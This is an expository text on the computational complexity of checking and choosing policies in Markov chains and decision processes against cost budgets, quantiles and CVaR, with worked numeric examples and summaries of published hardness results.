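Suppose a policy's Markov chain passes through four stages in a row, with costs of 3, 5, 6 and 7. The run incurs each cost independently with probability 1/2. The mean total is half the sum of the costs, 10.5. A cost of x incurred with probability 1/2 has variance x²/4, and the variances of independent costs add, so the variance of the total is (9 + 25 + 36 + 49)/4 = 29.75. A computer can work out both numbers in one pass through the list of costs, however long it is.

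No such sum gives the probability that the total stays within a budget of 10. Each run selects some of the four numbers, and all 16 selections are equally likely. Eight of them add up to at most 10: the empty selection, the four single numbers, and the pairs 3 + 5, 3 + 6 and 3 + 7. The probability is therefore 8/16. A budget of 10 also allows a shortcut, because swapping the selected numbers for the unselected ones turns a sum s into 21 − s, so exactly half of the selections have a sum of 10 or less. A budget of 13 has no such symmetry, and one has to find all 11 selections that fit.

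The mean and variance of the total don't determine the probability that it stays within budget either. The list 4, 5 and the list 1, 2, 6 both give a mean of 4.5 and a variance of 10.25, but the total stays within a budget of 3 with probability 1/4 for the first list and 1/2 for the second.

### Counting selections

For chains without cycles, Haase and Kiefer prove that checking a policy against a budget is PP-complete. The problem belongs to PP because a randomised machine can simulate the chain, keeping the current state and the running total in memory, and accept if the final total is within the budget. Its acceptance probability is exactly the probability that the policy stays within budget. Since no state can recur, the simulation takes no more steps than the chain has states.

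The chain may contain a transition with probability 1/3, which no fixed number of fair coin tosses can reproduce exactly. Haase and Kiefer (2015), in *The Complexity of the Kth Largest Subset Problem and Related Problems*, therefore count branches of the computation. They take a common multiple q of the transition probabilities' denominators and let the machine split into q branches at each random step. A third of these branches follow a transition that has probability 1/3. The number q may be enormous, but it has few enough digits for the machine to handle.

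The hardness proof starts from a logical formula with n variables. Deciding whether more than half of the 2ⁿ assignments satisfy the formula is a standard PP-complete problem. A known translation turns the formula into a list of m integers and a target T, such that the number of selections from the list that add up to T equals the number of satisfying assignments.

Suppose we had a fast method for answering budget questions. We could build a chain that adds each number on the list with probability 1/2, and ask whether the total stays within T with probability at least K/2ᵐ. A binary search over K would find M, the number of selections with a sum of at most T, in about m questions. Repeating the search with a budget of T − 1 would find N, the number of selections with a sum of at most T − 1, in about m more. M − N is then the number of selections that add up to exactly T, which equals the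 number of satisfying assignments. For the list 3, 5, 6, 7 and the target 10, M is 8 and N is 7, so exactly one selection adds up to 10, namely 3 and 7.

This argument is a Turing reduction. It uses many budget questions to answer one question about a formula, whereas the SUBSET SUM proof for variance needed only one. Even so, a polynomial-time algorithm for budget questions would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PP.

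Deciding whether at least K selections have a sum of at most B is called the Kth largest subset problem, although it concerns the Kth smallest. Michael Garey and David Johnson listed it as NP-hard in their 1979 catalogue of hard problems and said that nobody knew whether it was in NP. Ummels and Baier could likewise cite only NP-hardness for budget probabilities in Markov chains.

The problem is unlikely to be in NP. If it were, Toda's theorem implies that the whole polynomial hierarchy would collapse to the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with the help of answers to NP problems, which most experts don't believe. For an engineer, a claim about a budget is therefore hard to prove as well as hard to compute. One expensive run is enough to show that a policy can exceed its budget, but showing that it stays within the budget in at least 85% of runs requires accounting for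 exponentially many runs at once. Unless the hierarchy collapses, no general method can do that with a short certificate.

The chains in the proof only add up independent random numbers, a task that already comes up in practice. Haase and Kiefer apply their result to a message that travels along a fixed route through a network, where each link adds an independent random delay. Deciding whether the total delay stays within a limit with a required probability is PP-complete.

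The same counting problem appears in other measures of spread, such as the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of the total from its mean. Baier and colleagues prove that comparing this deviation with a given number is PP-hard, again for a fixed chain without cycles. For the list 3, 5, 6, 7, the mean is 10.5 and the mean absolute deviation is 4.5. The variance is easier to compute because squared distances can be expanded into terms that involve only one or two stages at a time, without looking at complete runs. An absolute distance is 10.5 minus the total for runs below the mean and the total minus 10.5 for runs above it, so averaging it requires knowing which runs fall on each side.

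### Moving the threshold to one half

PP is defined by comparing a probability with one half, but a budget question may use a different threshold, such as 85% or 99.9%. Haase and Kiefer handle these thresholds by adding a new starting state to the chain.

When τ is above 1/2, checking whether a chain stays within its budget with probability at least τ reduces to the same check with a threshold of 1/2. The reduction adds a new starting state, from which the run enters the original chain with probability 1/(2τ) and otherwise goes straight to the goal with a cost above the budget. If the original chain stays within the budget with probability q, the new chain does so with probability q/(2τ), which is at least 1/2 exactly when q is at least τ. For τ = 0.99, the run enters the original chain with probability about 0.505.

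If τ is below 1/2, the new state instead leads straight to the goal with probability p = (1/2 − τ)/(1 − τ), at a cost within the budget. The padded chain then stays within the budget with probability p + (1 − p)·q, which is again at least 1/2 exactly when q is at least τ.

Padding also works in the other direction, turning a question about the median into one about the worst 1% of runs. Given a chain for which it is hard to decide whether the total cost exceeds the budget with probability at most 1/2, we can add a starting state from which 98% of runs end immediately at no cost and 2% enter the original chain. The total cost now exceeds the budget with probability at most 1% exactly when it does so in the original chain with probability at most 1/2. The two questions are therefore equally hard in the worst case.

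So the difficulty doesn't come from the rarity of bad outcomes. It comes from the fact that the true probability may lie extremely close to the threshold. In a chain that makes a hundred fair coin tosses, two probabilities on opposite sides of 1/2 may differ by only 1/2¹⁰⁰. (Rarity does matter for simulation, which needs many runs to see a rare event at all.)

Only the two extreme probability thresholds are easy to check. The total cost stays within the budget with positive probability exactly when the lowest-cost possible run does, and a shortest-path algorithm finds the cost of that run. The total stays within the budget with probability one exactly when the highest-cost possible run does. In a chain without cycles, finding that run takes no longer than finding the lowest-cost one, and neither computation requires counting.

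### From thresholds to quantiles

Given a way to answer threshold questions, binary search finds the quantile for τ, which is the smallest budget that suffices with probability at least τ. A larger budget never lowers the probability of staying within it, so each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates.

The search needs an upper limit to start from, and in a chain with cycles the total may have none. Haase and Kiefer therefore compute a budget that is certain to suffice. Let n be the number of states, p_min the smallest positive transition probability and k_max the largest cost of a step. If τ is below 1, then

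B = k_max · ⌈ n · ( −ln(1 − τ) / p_minⁿ + 1 ) ⌉

is sufficient, where the brackets mean rounding up. The reason is that from every state some path leads to the goal in at most n steps, and a run follows that path with probability at least p_minⁿ. The probability that a run is still going after n steps is therefore at most 1 − p_minⁿ, and after ℓ blocks of n steps it is at most (1 − p_minⁿ) to the power ℓ. Once this is no larger than 1 − τ, enough runs have finished, and none of them has paid more than k_max per step.

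With ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1, step costs of up to 100 and τ = 0.99, the formula gives a limit of about 4.6·10¹³, far more than any real plan would need. Binary search still finds the exact quantile with about 46 threshold questions, because the number of questions grows with the number of digits in the limit rather than with the limit itself. The number of digits grows only polynomially with the length of the input, so computing quantiles is at most polynomially harder than computing threshold probabilities.

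Computing the VaR of a fixed policy is at least as hard as checking that policy against a budget. The total cost stays within B with probability at least τ exactly when its τ-quantile, the VaR at level τ, is at most B. Computing that quantile and comparing it with B therefore settles the budget check.

### Chains with cycles

Many policies repeat an action until it succeeds. *Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images* (Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey, 2016) gives the example of airport security. Nine passengers in ten go through a standard 20-minute check. The others go through an extended check, which consists of a 15-minute stage, any additional 5-minute screenings, and a final 10-minute stage. After the first stage and after each additional screening, the probability of a further screening is 0.2. The mean time is about 20.6 minutes, and 99.6% of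 passengers get through within 30 minutes. (The figures printed in the paper, 21.3 minutes and 99.996%, don't follow from the probabilities in its text.) To promise a time that holds for 99.999% of passengers, an operator has to allow 50 minutes, which is enough for five additional screenings.

This chain is easy because its only cycle is simple and its budget is small. In general, the argument for membership in PP fails for chains with cycles. If each attempt costs 1 and the budget is 2³⁰, a run may repeat the cycle a billion times before reaching the budget, and a polynomial-time machine cannot simulate a run that long.

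The exact answer may also be too long to write down. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the total stays within 2³⁰ with probability 1 − (3/4)^(2³⁰). Written as a fraction, this number has a denominator of more than two billion binary digits. A short calculation still produces it, by squaring repeatedly, thirty times in all, starting from 3/4, and then subtracting the result from 1.

A list of such instructions is called a straight-line program. It starts with the number 1, and each instruction adds, subtracts or multiplies two earlier results. PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether the final result is positive. When a program subtracts one very large number from another, the two may share a great many leading digits, and nobody knows a fast general method to tell which is larger.

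The problem is central to numerical computing. *On the Hardness of PosSLP* (Bürgisser and Jindal, 2023) explains that an algorithm for it could compute the value of any arithmetic expression given by a short program to a desired number of significant digits, and that the converse also holds. A fast algorithm for it would also settle whether a sum of square roots such as √a₁ + … + √aₙ reaches a given integer k, a problem that has been open since the 1970s and arises when comparing the lengths of two routes in the plane.

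### Addition as branching, multiplication as sequence

Haase and Kiefer prove that checking a policy against a budget condition is at least as hard as PosSLP. They reduce from the problem of deciding which of two numbers is larger when both are computed using only addition and multiplication. Excluding subtraction doesn't make the problem easier, because all the subtractions in a program can be replaced by a single comparison at the end.

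Each instruction becomes a piece of the chain with an entrance and an exit, and the number of valid routes between them equals the result of the instruction. The constant 1 becomes a single edge. For an addition, the entrance branches into the pieces for the two numbers, so if one has 3 valid routes and the other has 4, there are 7 in all. For a multiplication, the run passes through one piece and then the other, which gives 3·4 = 12 routes.

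A program builds large results by reusing earlier ones. If each use had its own copy, a program that squares a number thirty times would need about a billion copies of the original piece, so all uses share one piece. To square a number, the run passes through the piece for that number, returns to the entrance and passes through it again, which creates the cycles.

A shared piece has several ways out, so a run may leave by the wrong one or go round too often. To exclude such runs, Haase and Kiefer label the edges and prescribe how often a valid run uses each label. A multiplication doubles the prescribed numbers for all labels of earlier instructions, since the run passes through two earlier pieces. After thirty multiplications the numbers are around 2³⁰, but each takes only about thirty binary digits to write.

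The next step turns the labels into costs. Suppose a valid route uses label a twice and label b once. If a costs 1 and b costs 4, this route costs 6, but so does a route that uses a six times. Adding 16 to the cost of every edge raises a to 17 and b to 20. The valid route then costs 54, and no other combination of 17s and 20s adds up to 54. In general, each label gets its own digit in a number system with a large enough base, and one more digit counts the edges. The total then equals a target T exactly when the run uses every label the prescribed number of times.

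The chain also has to choose among its edges at random. Extra edges that lead to failure give every valid route the same probability 1/m, where m depends only on the size of the program. A program with result v therefore becomes a chain whose total equals T with probability v/m. The number m is huge. For a program with 61 alternating levels of addition and multiplication, it is divisible by 2 to the power 2³¹ − 1.

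We still have to compare v₁ and v₂, the results of two programs. Let T₁ and T₂ be the targets of their chains, and let H be so large that the cost of the chain for v₂ exceeds H with probability below 1/m. The formula for a sufficient budget gives such an H, which has a manageable number of digits because it depends only on the logarithm of m. A combined chain tosses a fair coin and runs the chain for v₂ on tails. On heads, it adds H + 1 to the cost and then runs the chain for v₁.

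Now call a total acceptable if it is at most H but different from T₂, or if it equals H + 1 + T₁. After heads, an acceptable total has probability v₁/m. After tails, it has probability 1 − v₂/m, apart from an error smaller than 1/m. Altogether the probability is

1/2 + (v₁ − v₂)/(2m),

with an error smaller than 1/(2m). Since v₁ and v₂ are integers, the probability is above 1/2 if v₁ is larger and below 1/2 if v₂ is larger. To rule out ties, one can compare 2v₁ with 2v₂ + 1 instead, which are never equal.

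Under the condition in this proof, the total must be at most T₂ − 1, between T₂ + 1 and H, or equal to H + 1 + T₁. This takes several inequalities, the same number for every program, whereas a plain budget of the form "total at most B" takes only one. Haase and Kiefer do not prove PosSLP-hardness for a plain budget, although PP-hardness already holds for one. In the PP-hardness proof, a single total was isolated by subtracting two counts, each of which took about m questions to find. With cycles, the probabilities may have exponentially many digits, so finding them the same way would take exponentially many questions.

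### Upper bounds

The algorithm based on the expanded state space may need exponential time and memory. For a fixed policy, Haase and Kiefer show that polynomial memory is enough. A randomised machine can simulate the chain step by step, storing only the current state and the running total, and it can stop updating the total once it exceeds the largest number in the condition. The simulation may take exponentially long, but Janos Simon proved in 1977 that any problem such a machine decides by accepting with probability at least 1/2 is in PSPACE.

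Haase and Kiefer left open whether the problem is also PSPACE-hard. Their later paper with Lohrey places it in the counting hierarchy, so it probably isn't. The counting hierarchy is a series of classes that begins with PP. Each further level contains the problems that a PP machine can solve with a subroutine for a problem in the level below. The whole hierarchy lies inside PSPACE, and most experts believe it is smaller.

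The proof groups runs by how often they use each edge. All runs in a group have the same total cost and the same probability, so the proof only needs to count them. Suppose each attempt at a task has three possible outcomes: success at no cost (probability 0.5), failure at a cost of 3 (probability 0.3), and failure at a cost of 5 (probability 0.2). A run with i failures of cost 3 and j failures of cost 5 has probability 0.3ⁱ·0.2ʲ·0.5, and the failures can occur in (i + j)!/(i!·j!) orders. Seven pairs (i, j) fit within a budget of 10, and adding up their contributions gives a 0.8885 probability of staying within budget.

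In a more complicated chain, not every order of the edges forms a connected route. Haase and colleagues count the possible orders with the BEST theorem, a formula for the number of closed tours that use every edge of a directed graph exactly once. The formula multiplies a determinant by a product of factorials. There may be exponentially many groups, and the numbers may be exponentially long, but computing any single digit of the result is still in the counting hierarchy.

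*Computing Quantiles in Markov Chains with Multi-Dimensional Costs* (Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey, 2017) extends the method to runs that accumulate several costs at once, such as energy and time. It is unknown whether the probability that a run satisfies a condition on several costs is always rational, or whether an algorithm can always compute it exactly. The paper's algorithm approximates this probability to any desired precision, and a decision version of the problem again lies in the counting hierarchy.

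How much harder cycles make the problem depends on how hard PosSLP is, and little is certain about that. Nobody has proved outright that PosSLP is NP-hard, but Bürgisser and Jindal show that if a conjecture about polynomials holds, a fast randomised algorithm for PosSLP would give one for every problem in NP. Their proof translates a 3SAT formula into a polynomial whose graph touches zero if the formula is satisfiable and stays above zero otherwise. Removing repeated factors turns each touching point into a crossing, where the polynomial changes sign, and an algorithm for PosSLP can detect this change by testing random points. The conjecture says that removing repeated factors doesn't make the shortest program for a polynomial much longer, and that a randomised algorithm can find the new program.

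For an upper bound, Haase and Kiefer cite a proof that PosSLP lies in the fourth level of the counting hierarchy. Meiburg (2026), in *∃ℝ ⊆ CH*, claims that it lies in the second level, and more precisely that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can solve it if the algorithm can get answers to PP problems in a single step. By Meiburg's account, ChatGPT wrote essentially the whole manuscript, and a group of researchers is still working through the proof, so the result is not yet established.

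If the claim holds, it also applies to budget questions, because it covers the problem of finding the sign of one chosen coefficient of a polynomial given by a short program. To put a budget question in this form, let the coefficient of xⁱ be the probability that the total cost is i. For attempts that cost 3 each, succeed with probability 1/4 and are repeated until one succeeds, this gives (1/4)·x³·(1 + u + u² + …) with u = (3/4)·x³. A short program can compute the series as far as needed, because (1 + u)(1 + u²)(1 + u⁴) already contains all powers up to u⁷, and each further factor doubles the range. Multiplying by 1 + x + x² + … adds up the coefficients, so the coefficient of x^B becomes the probability of staying within B. The same expansion works for other chains once the zero-cost steps are merged. Checking a policy would then be at most one level above PP, with or without cycles.

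### When the check is easy

PP-hardness depends on large numbers. When the costs are small integers, we can use the table for SUBSET SUM to count selections as well as find them. Let N(j) be the number of selections with sum j from the part of the list processed so far. For each new number k, N(j) becomes the old N(j) plus the old N(j − k). Processing 3, 5, 6 and 7 gives N(j) = 1 for each of the sums 0, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, for a total of 8 selections within the budget. A list of a hundred numbers below 1,000 has 2¹⁰⁰ selections, but its table has only about ten million entries.

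The expanded state space does the same for any chain. In a chain without cycles that has N states and step costs of at most c, the total cost can't exceed c·N, so the expanded space has at most N·(c·N + 1) states. The probabilities also stay short when written out, because each is a multiple of 1/D, where D is the product of the denominators in the model. An exact check therefore takes polynomial time when c is small. It also takes polynomial time in chains with cycles if the budget is small, because a run can take only a few costly steps before it exceeds the budget.

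Small step costs alone are not quite enough to make the check easy if the chain has cycles and the budget is large. When every step costs 1, the probability that the total exceeds B is a sum of entries of the B-th power of the transition matrix. Repeated squaring computes this power in about log B rounds. Ummels and Baier use a recursion of this kind to find quantiles of Markov chains in pseudo-polynomial time, and in polynomial time if all costs are 0 or 1. These bounds can only refer to the number of arithmetic operations, because the exact fractions roughly double in length with every squaring. If the probability is very close to the threshold, deciding whether it is above or below may require all those digits. Haase and colleagues describe the general problem of finding the sign of such an expression in a high matrix power, which is no harder than PosSLP, but a polynomial-time algorithm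 is known only for very small matrices.

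## Choosing a policy to stay within a budget

As in the earlier fork example, a planner trying to stay within a budget may have to choose differently depending on the running total. Haase and Kiefer illustrate this with a similar model in which the budget is 5. The first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The planner then picks either a safe action, which costs 3, or a gamble, which costs 1 or 6 with equal probability.

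| Policy | Possible totals | Mean | Probability of at most 5 | Probability of at most 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 4, 6 | 5 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Always gamble | 2, 4, 7, 9 | 5.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Safe after 1, gamble after 3 | 4, 9 | 5.25 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

After a first cost of 3, the safe action always brings the total to 6, which is over budget, so the risky action can do no worse. No policy that ignores the running total stays within the budget with probability above 1/2, even if it chooses between the two actions at random.

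The policy with the lowest expected cost always chooses the safe option, which costs 3, because the gamble costs 3.5 on average. With a budget of 5, this policy goes over budget in half of all runs. The best policy for that budget has an expected cost 0.25 higher but goes over in only a quarter of runs. If the budget rises to 6, the safe policy never goes over, while the other still does in a quarter of runs, so a planner has to know the budget before choosing a policy.

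In *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (2011), Xu and Mannor found the same pattern in a model of machine maintenance with four states of wear and 20 steps. At each step the planner either replaces the machine at a random cost or lets it wear further at no cost. They computed the policy with the lowest expected cost and, for each of the budgets 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the policy most likely to stay within it. In 1,000 simulated runs per policy, the policy computed for each budget stayed within that budget more often than the others did.

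Randomising doesn't help a planner who only wants to maximise the probability of staying within the budget. A randomised policy is equivalent to choosing a deterministic policy at random, and its success probability is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well. Randomising can help if the planner wants the lowest mean cost subject to a minimum probability of success. Suppose the total in the example must stay within 5 with probability at least 5/8. The only deterministic policy that achieves this has a mean of 5.25. Tossing a coin at the start to choose between that policy and always playing safe succeeds with probability exactly 5/8 and has a mean of 5.125. Xu and Mannor solve both versions in pseudo-polynomial time on the expanded state space.

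They also argue that both versions are NP-hard, by reduction from the knapsack problem, which is to decide whether some selection of items has a total value of at least V and a total weight of at most W. In the i-th state of their model, the policy either skips the i-th item or takes it for a reward equal to its value. If it takes an item of weight w, the run continues with probability 1/2ʷ and otherwise incurs a ruinous loss. A policy that takes items of total weight w therefore avoids the loss with probability 1/2ʷ, so a policy can reach a reward of V with probability at least 1/2ᵂ exactly when a suitable selection exists.

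This argument has a gap. Writing 1/2ʷ as an ordinary fraction takes about w binary digits, so large weights make the model exponentially long. The knapsack problem is easy when the weights are small, so the proof works only if the model's probabilities can be written as powers. The conclusion is still correct, because a model with one action per state is a fixed policy, for which the budget check is already PP-hard, and adding real choices makes the problem harder.

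### Recomputing instead of storing

In a model without cycles, a short recursion gives the best probability of success. Write W(s, r) for the highest probability of finishing within the budget B from state s with a running total of r. Each action has several possible outcomes, each with a next state s′, a cost k and a probability p. Then

W(s, r) = max over a of Σ p · W(s′, r + k),

where the sum runs over the outcomes of action a. At the goal, W is 1 if r is at most B and 0 otherwise. In the example, a running total of 1 gives max(1, 1/2) = 1 and a running total of 3 gives max(0, 1/2) = 1/2, so the value at the start is their average, 3/4.

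A program that stores every value of W needs a table as large as the expanded state space. Haase and Kiefer avoid the table by recomputing each value whenever the recursion needs it. The program then stores only the chain of unfinished calls that led to the current one, which is no longer than the number of states because no state can recur. The probabilities also stay short to write down, for the same reason as under a fixed policy.

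The problem is therefore in PSPACE, even if the condition on the total combines several budget inequalities, but the recursion is slow. With sixty successive decisions, two actions for each and two outcomes per action, it makes about 10³⁶ calls at its lowest level, many of them for pairs of state and running total that it has already evaluated.

### A game against coin tosses

Haase and Kiefer prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for models without cycles, even for a single budget, so it is as hard as any problem that can be solved with polynomial memory. Their proof starts from a two-player version of SUBSET SUM, in which the players take turns deciding whether to include the next number in a list. The first player wins if the included numbers add up to exactly T. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is PSPACE-complete.

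With the list 3, 2, 2, 0 and the target 5, the first player can guarantee a sum of 5 by taking the 3, then taking the third number if and only if the opponent left the second. With the list 3, 2, 1, 0, the opponent can prevent this by leaving the 2, since the sum is then at most 4.

Suppose fair coin tosses replace the opponent and each number taken adds its value to the cost. A strategy that beats every opponent makes the total equal T in every run. If no such strategy exists, every policy misses T with positive probability. Deciding whether a policy can hit an exact total with certainty is therefore PSPACE-hard. But if the total only had to stay within a budget of T, the first player could keep it low by leaving every number, so staying within budget would not require winning the game.

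The model therefore has to give the planner a reason to spend. Haase and Kiefer treat one decision and the coin toss after it as a single step. If a step costs k, the run ends right after it with probability k/M, where M is a very large number. A run that ends this way within the budget counts as a success. Because M is so large, nearly all runs continue to a last state that pushes them over the budget, and they fail. The probability of success is close to C/M, where C is the amount spent before the run exceeds the budget. The planner maximises this probability by spending as much as possible without exceeding the budget.

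Each step also has a fixed extra cost ℓ, so large that the run can't use up the budget before the last step. For a list of n numbers, the budget is B = (n/2)·ℓ + T. The run's total cost is exactly B if and only if the total in the game is T.

For both lists above, the formulas in the proof give ℓ = 13, B = 31 and M = 10,816, and the required probability of success is 30.875/M. With the list 3, 2, 2, 0, the winning strategy always spends 31. It succeeds with probability about 30.978/M, slightly less than 31/M because a run that ends after the first step cannot end again after the second. With the list 3, 2, 1, 0, the best policy spends 31 if the coin takes the 2 and 30 if it doesn't. It spends 30.5 on average, so no policy succeeds with probability above 30.5/M.

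The general proof follows the same pattern. There are 2^(n/2) possible sequences of coin tosses. If a policy misses the target for any of them, its average useful spending is at most B − 1/2^(n/2). The required probability is halfway between (B − 1/2^(n/2))/M and B/M. M is large enough that the small correction for runs that could have ended twice doesn't matter.

The required probability in this example is about 0.29%, which is far too low for a safety target. But the padding described for fixed policies can also raise this requirement to 50% or 99% without making the problem easier.

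The result also implies that policies that look only at the state, ignoring the running total, must sometimes do worse than the best policy, unless the counting hierarchy collapses, which is widely believed not to happen. If every model without cycles had such a policy that did as well as the best one, one could guess its table of actions, which is short, and check the guess with a subroutine for PP problems. A PSPACE-complete problem would then lie low in the counting hierarchy, and the whole hierarchy would collapse to that level.

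### Hitting an exact total with certainty

If the model has cycles, a run may take exponentially many steps before the budget runs out, so the recursion no longer fits in polynomial memory. The expanded state space still gives an exponential-time algorithm. For conditions that combine several budget inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", Haase and Kiefer prove that the problem is EXPTIME-complete.

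The proof uses the condition that the total is exactly T. This combines two inequalities, since the total must be at most T and greater than T − 1. The condition must hold with probability one.

The hardness proof is a reduction from countdown games, which two players play on a graph with positive numbers on its edges. In each round, the first player picks a number that appears on some edge out of the current state, and the second player picks one of the outgoing edges with that number. The first player wins if the sum of the chosen numbers reaches exactly T.

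For example, suppose the first player can pick 2 or 5 in state A but only 3 in state B. After a 2, the second player chooses whether to go to A or B, and after a 3 or 5, the game goes to A. Starting in A with a target of 7, the first player wins by picking 5 and then 2. With a target of 4, the first player loses, because 5 is too large and after a 2 the second player can move to B, where 3 overshoots the target. Deciding who wins such a game is EXPTIME-complete, because the numbers can have many digits and play can go around the graph exponentially many times.

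In the MDP, the policy chooses the numbers and the edges are drawn at random. However, a countdown game has no goal state, and the total cost makes sense only if the run reaches one. Haase and Kiefer therefore add two exits. The policy can stop at any time at no cost. After any move, the run can also enter a final phase at random, where the policy chooses whether to add 1 to the total cost, then 2, then 4, and so on up to the largest power of two that does not exceed T. Like binary digits, these amounts can make up any missing sum from 0 to T.

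If the first player has a winning strategy, a policy that copies it hits T with certainty. It stops when the sum reaches T, and if a random transition diverts the run earlier, the policy adds exactly the amount still missing. If the second player has a winning strategy, the random transitions match it with positive probability, and any policy then stops short of T or overshoots it. The argument works for any positive probabilities.

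Besides applying to the variance penalty, this result settles the complexity of a problem in which each step produces both a cost and a benefit. Deciding whether some policy is certain to gain a benefit of at least U at a cost of at most C is EXPTIME-complete. This follows from the case where every step adds the same amount to both, and U and C both equal T.

### A single budget when the model has cycles

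Planners most often ask whether some policy keeps the total within one budget with a given probability. This problem is PSPACE-hard, even in models without cycles, and the exponential-time algorithm solves it, but nobody has proved that it is EXPTIME-hard. Haase and Kiefer left open whether it is in PSPACE. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (Piribauer and Baier, 2024) gives the same two bounds, and no published proof appears to have closed the gap since.

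The method of offsetting spending with small chances of success does not carry over. With exponentially many coin tosses, a single sequence of results can have a probability such as (1/2)^(2ⁿ). To detect a policy that fails only on that sequence, the translation would have to set a required probability with exponentially many digits, too many to write down in polynomial time.

Finding the best policy for a single budget is a slightly different task. If every step costs 1, staying within a budget of H means reaching the goal within H steps. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proves that deciding whether a given action is an optimal first move is EXPTIME-complete when the input gives H in binary. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore find even the first action of an optimal policy. The problem is hard even when step costs are small, because the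 budget can be exponentially large in the length of the input.

Their proof analyzes value iteration, the standard method for such problems, which applies the Bellman equation H times. Suppose that each random step has two equally likely outcomes and that the run must reach the goal after exactly H steps. After i rounds, the best probabilities multiplied by 2ⁱ are integers. Each round follows the same short list of instructions, which compute the new integers by adding pairs of old ones and keeping the larger sum. Balaji and colleagues show that repeating such a list H times can reproduce any computation that takes exponential time. They then extend the result to the problem of reaching the goal within H steps.

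This doesn't settle how hard it is to decide whether some policy reaches a given probability of success. Two first actions may lead to success probabilities that agree for exponentially many digits before they differ. Choosing the better action can then mean comparing exponentially many digits, whereas a required probability such as 85% or 99.9% has only a few. Balaji and colleagues leave open the corresponding problem of deciding whether some policy reaches a given expected reward within H steps.

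### Guarantees for every policy

Checking that every policy stays within the budget with the required probability means searching for an adversary who picks actions that make the total exceed the budget too often.

When a condition combines several inequalities, its negation does too, so Haase and Kiefer can reuse their earlier results. The problem is EXPTIME-complete in general and PSPACE-complete without cycles. A single budget needs a separate argument because the negation of "at most B" is "more than B", so the adversary now seeks high totals.

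Haase and Kiefer adapt the game against coin tosses so that a step that would cost k instead ends the run with probability k/M and adds nothing to the total, which leaves the adversary short of the minimum they must spend. Each further unit they spend increases the risk that the run ends too soon, so they do best if they can hit the minimum exactly, as in the original game. For models without cycles, deciding whether all policies keep to a single budget is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether some policy does.

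### Budgets that suffice with certainty

As with a fixed policy, the problem becomes easy if the budget has to suffice with probability one, or only with positive probability. Ummels and Baier compute the smallest such budget in polynomial time, whether it must suffice under the best policy or under every policy. The number of arithmetic operations does not depend on the size of the costs.

Their method resembles Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths. It attaches costs to states and starts by giving every goal the value 0. It then processes the values found so far in increasing order. For each value r, it looks for states with an action after which the run is certain to reach states with values of at most r, possibly after passing through zero-cost states. Each state it finds gets the value r plus its own cost. Because costs are never negative, states found later can't have values smaller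 than the current r, so the algorithm never revises a value.

Suppose a state costs 4 and offers two actions. The first leads with equal probability to a state with value 3 or a state with value 10, and the second always leads to a state with value 8. Staying within budget in every case requires 4 + 10 = 14 under the first action and 4 + 8 = 12 under the second, so the smallest budget that some policy can guarantee is 12. If staying within budget only has to be possible, 4 + 3 = 7 is enough, because the first action can lead to the state with value 3. If every policy must be guaranteed to stay within budget, the budget has to cover the worst outcome of both actions, so it must be at least 14.

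This calculation does not use the running total, because a planner who insists on certainty never has to weigh a better chance after one outcome against a worse chance after another. The state alone determines how much more money the run needs. For probabilities strictly between zero and one, Ummels and Baier use the expanded state space and solve a linear program for one candidate budget after another, which takes exponential time. Haase and Kiefer's formula for a sufficient budget holds for every policy, so a binary search can test far fewer candidates.

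Requiring certainty makes the problem easy only when the condition is a single upper limit. Deciding whether a policy can hit an exact total with certainty is EXPTIME-complete, as the countdown games show. The difference is similar when the planner counts steps instead of costs. Balaji and colleagues point out that deciding whether a policy can surely arrive within H steps takes polynomial time, but the same question for exactly H steps is PSPACE-complete.

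### Several limits at once

A traveller may want to arrive within an hour in 95% of cases and also keep fuel consumption below a certain level in half of them. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, study such lists of requirements, where each has its own limit and probability and a single policy must meet them all. The policy may have to choose at random. If one route meets only the time limit and the other only the fuel limit, and each limit has to hold with probability 1/2, the traveller must toss a coin to choose between them. For non-negative costs, Randour and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the size of the list, including the digits of the limits. It is therefore suited to large models with few requirements and small numbers. If all the limits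 apply to the same cost and share one goal, time pseudo-polynomial in the list is enough, as it is for a single limit. If there are several kinds of cost and they can be negative as well as positive, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every model.

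## Conditional value-at-risk

If a run yields a single payoff at its end, a planner can limit the CVaR of that payoff in polynomial time. Křetínský and Meggendorfer proved that this holds even when the planner also limits the mean and a quantile. When cost accumulates over the steps of a run, the known algorithms take exponential time.

### A single payoff

Suppose each goal has a payoff, and a run's outcome is the payoff of the goal it reaches, regardless of the steps taken to reach it. Higher payoffs are better, so the worst 20% of outcomes are the lowest 20%, and the planner aims for a high CVaR.

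A model with N states has at most N different payoffs. Under a fixed policy, solving linear equations gives the probability of ending in each goal. Sorting the goals by payoff then gives the whole payoff distribution, from which the mean, quantiles and CVaR can be computed. This works even if the chain has cycles and the payoffs have many digits.

Křetínský and Meggendorfer again use a linear program over flows to choose a policy, adding a variable x(g) for the probability of ending in each goal g. The mean payoff is the sum of x(g)·r(g) over all goals, where r(g) is the payoff of g, so a limit on the mean is a linear constraint.

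The CVaR is harder to express because the policy determines which goals belong to the worst fraction t. The algorithm therefore guesses the VaR. For a guess v, each goal gets a further variable w(g), the part of x(g) that belongs to the worst fraction:

- w(g) = x(g) if r(g) is below v,
- 0 ≤ w(g) ≤ x(g) if r(g) equals v,
- w(g) = 0 if r(g) is above v,
- the sum of all w(g) is t.

The second line splits the probability at v, as the definition of CVaR requires when the distribution has jumps. The CVaR is at least c when the sum of w(g)·r(g) is at least t·c, which is also a linear constraint. Since the VaR must be one of the payoffs, the algorithm solves at most N linear programs.

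The method also works for infinite runs whose payoff is the long-run average reward per step. Every such run eventually stays within one part of the model. The best average within each part can be computed separately, so each part can be treated as a goal with a known payoff.

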